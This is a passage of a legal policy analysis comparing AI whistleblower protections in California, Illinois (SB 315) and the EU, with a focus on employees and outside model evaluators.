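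An employee's protection depends on whom they tell. California's statute covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a covered job who has authority to investigate the problem. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. Neither list includes journalists or outside evaluators, even those working on site. For example, if an OpenAI safety researcher believed that Apollo Research had been shown the wrong logs, the California statute's special protection would apply if she told the attorney general but not if she told Apollo. Telling Apollo would probably fix the problem faster.

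In California, employees can sue to enforce the rule against retaliation, and a court can order the company to stop while the case is going on. Employees who win can recover legal fees. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Illinois copied the prohibition but none of these provisions. SB 315 doesn't list retaliation among the violations that carry a fine, and it creates no private right to sue. An Illinois employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves intact.

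Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A director accused in a report does not receive it.

Even a successful report may not lead to publicity, because both states exempt these reports from public records requests. In California, officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing the risk to trade secrets and public safety, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised information each year. The company's name becomes public if the state sues.

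Outside evaluators have less whistleblower protection than the employees whose work they check. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Evaluators from METR or Transluce aren't even contractors in the ordinary sense, since they work for separate organisations that may take no money from the developer.

A court would probably conclude that the legislature didn't mean the definition to cover embedded evaluators who work for outside organizations. The legislature removed contractors, and the rest of the section is about a company's own staff, with its managers, workplace notices and internal reporting channel. A lawyer might still argue that these evaluators are covered, because the definition includes "an employee responsible for assessing" the risk of critical incidents and doesn't specify whose employee. If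 that argument succeeded, a developer's contract that stopped an evaluator from going to the attorney general would be unlawful, but evaluators would be unwise to rely on it.

Illinois made audits compulsory and gave auditors a right to see the documents, but its law states no protection for auditors who go to the attorney general about a redaction they consider dishonest. Auditors have the signed report, and the developer must keep the unredacted original for as long as the model is deployed and for five years after that, so the evidence should be available if an investigation starts.

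Whistleblowers have better protection in the EU. Its whistleblower directive now covers breaches of the AI Act and protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed and the staff of contractors and suppliers. Contracts can't waive these rights. The directive also allows a person to go public if the authorities fail to act on a report within three months, or six in justified cases, or if the public is in imminent danger. An evaluator hired to test a model in Paris would have a reasonable claim to this protection, but METR's staff in Berkeley, who have done most of the embedded work so far, would find it much harder to use.
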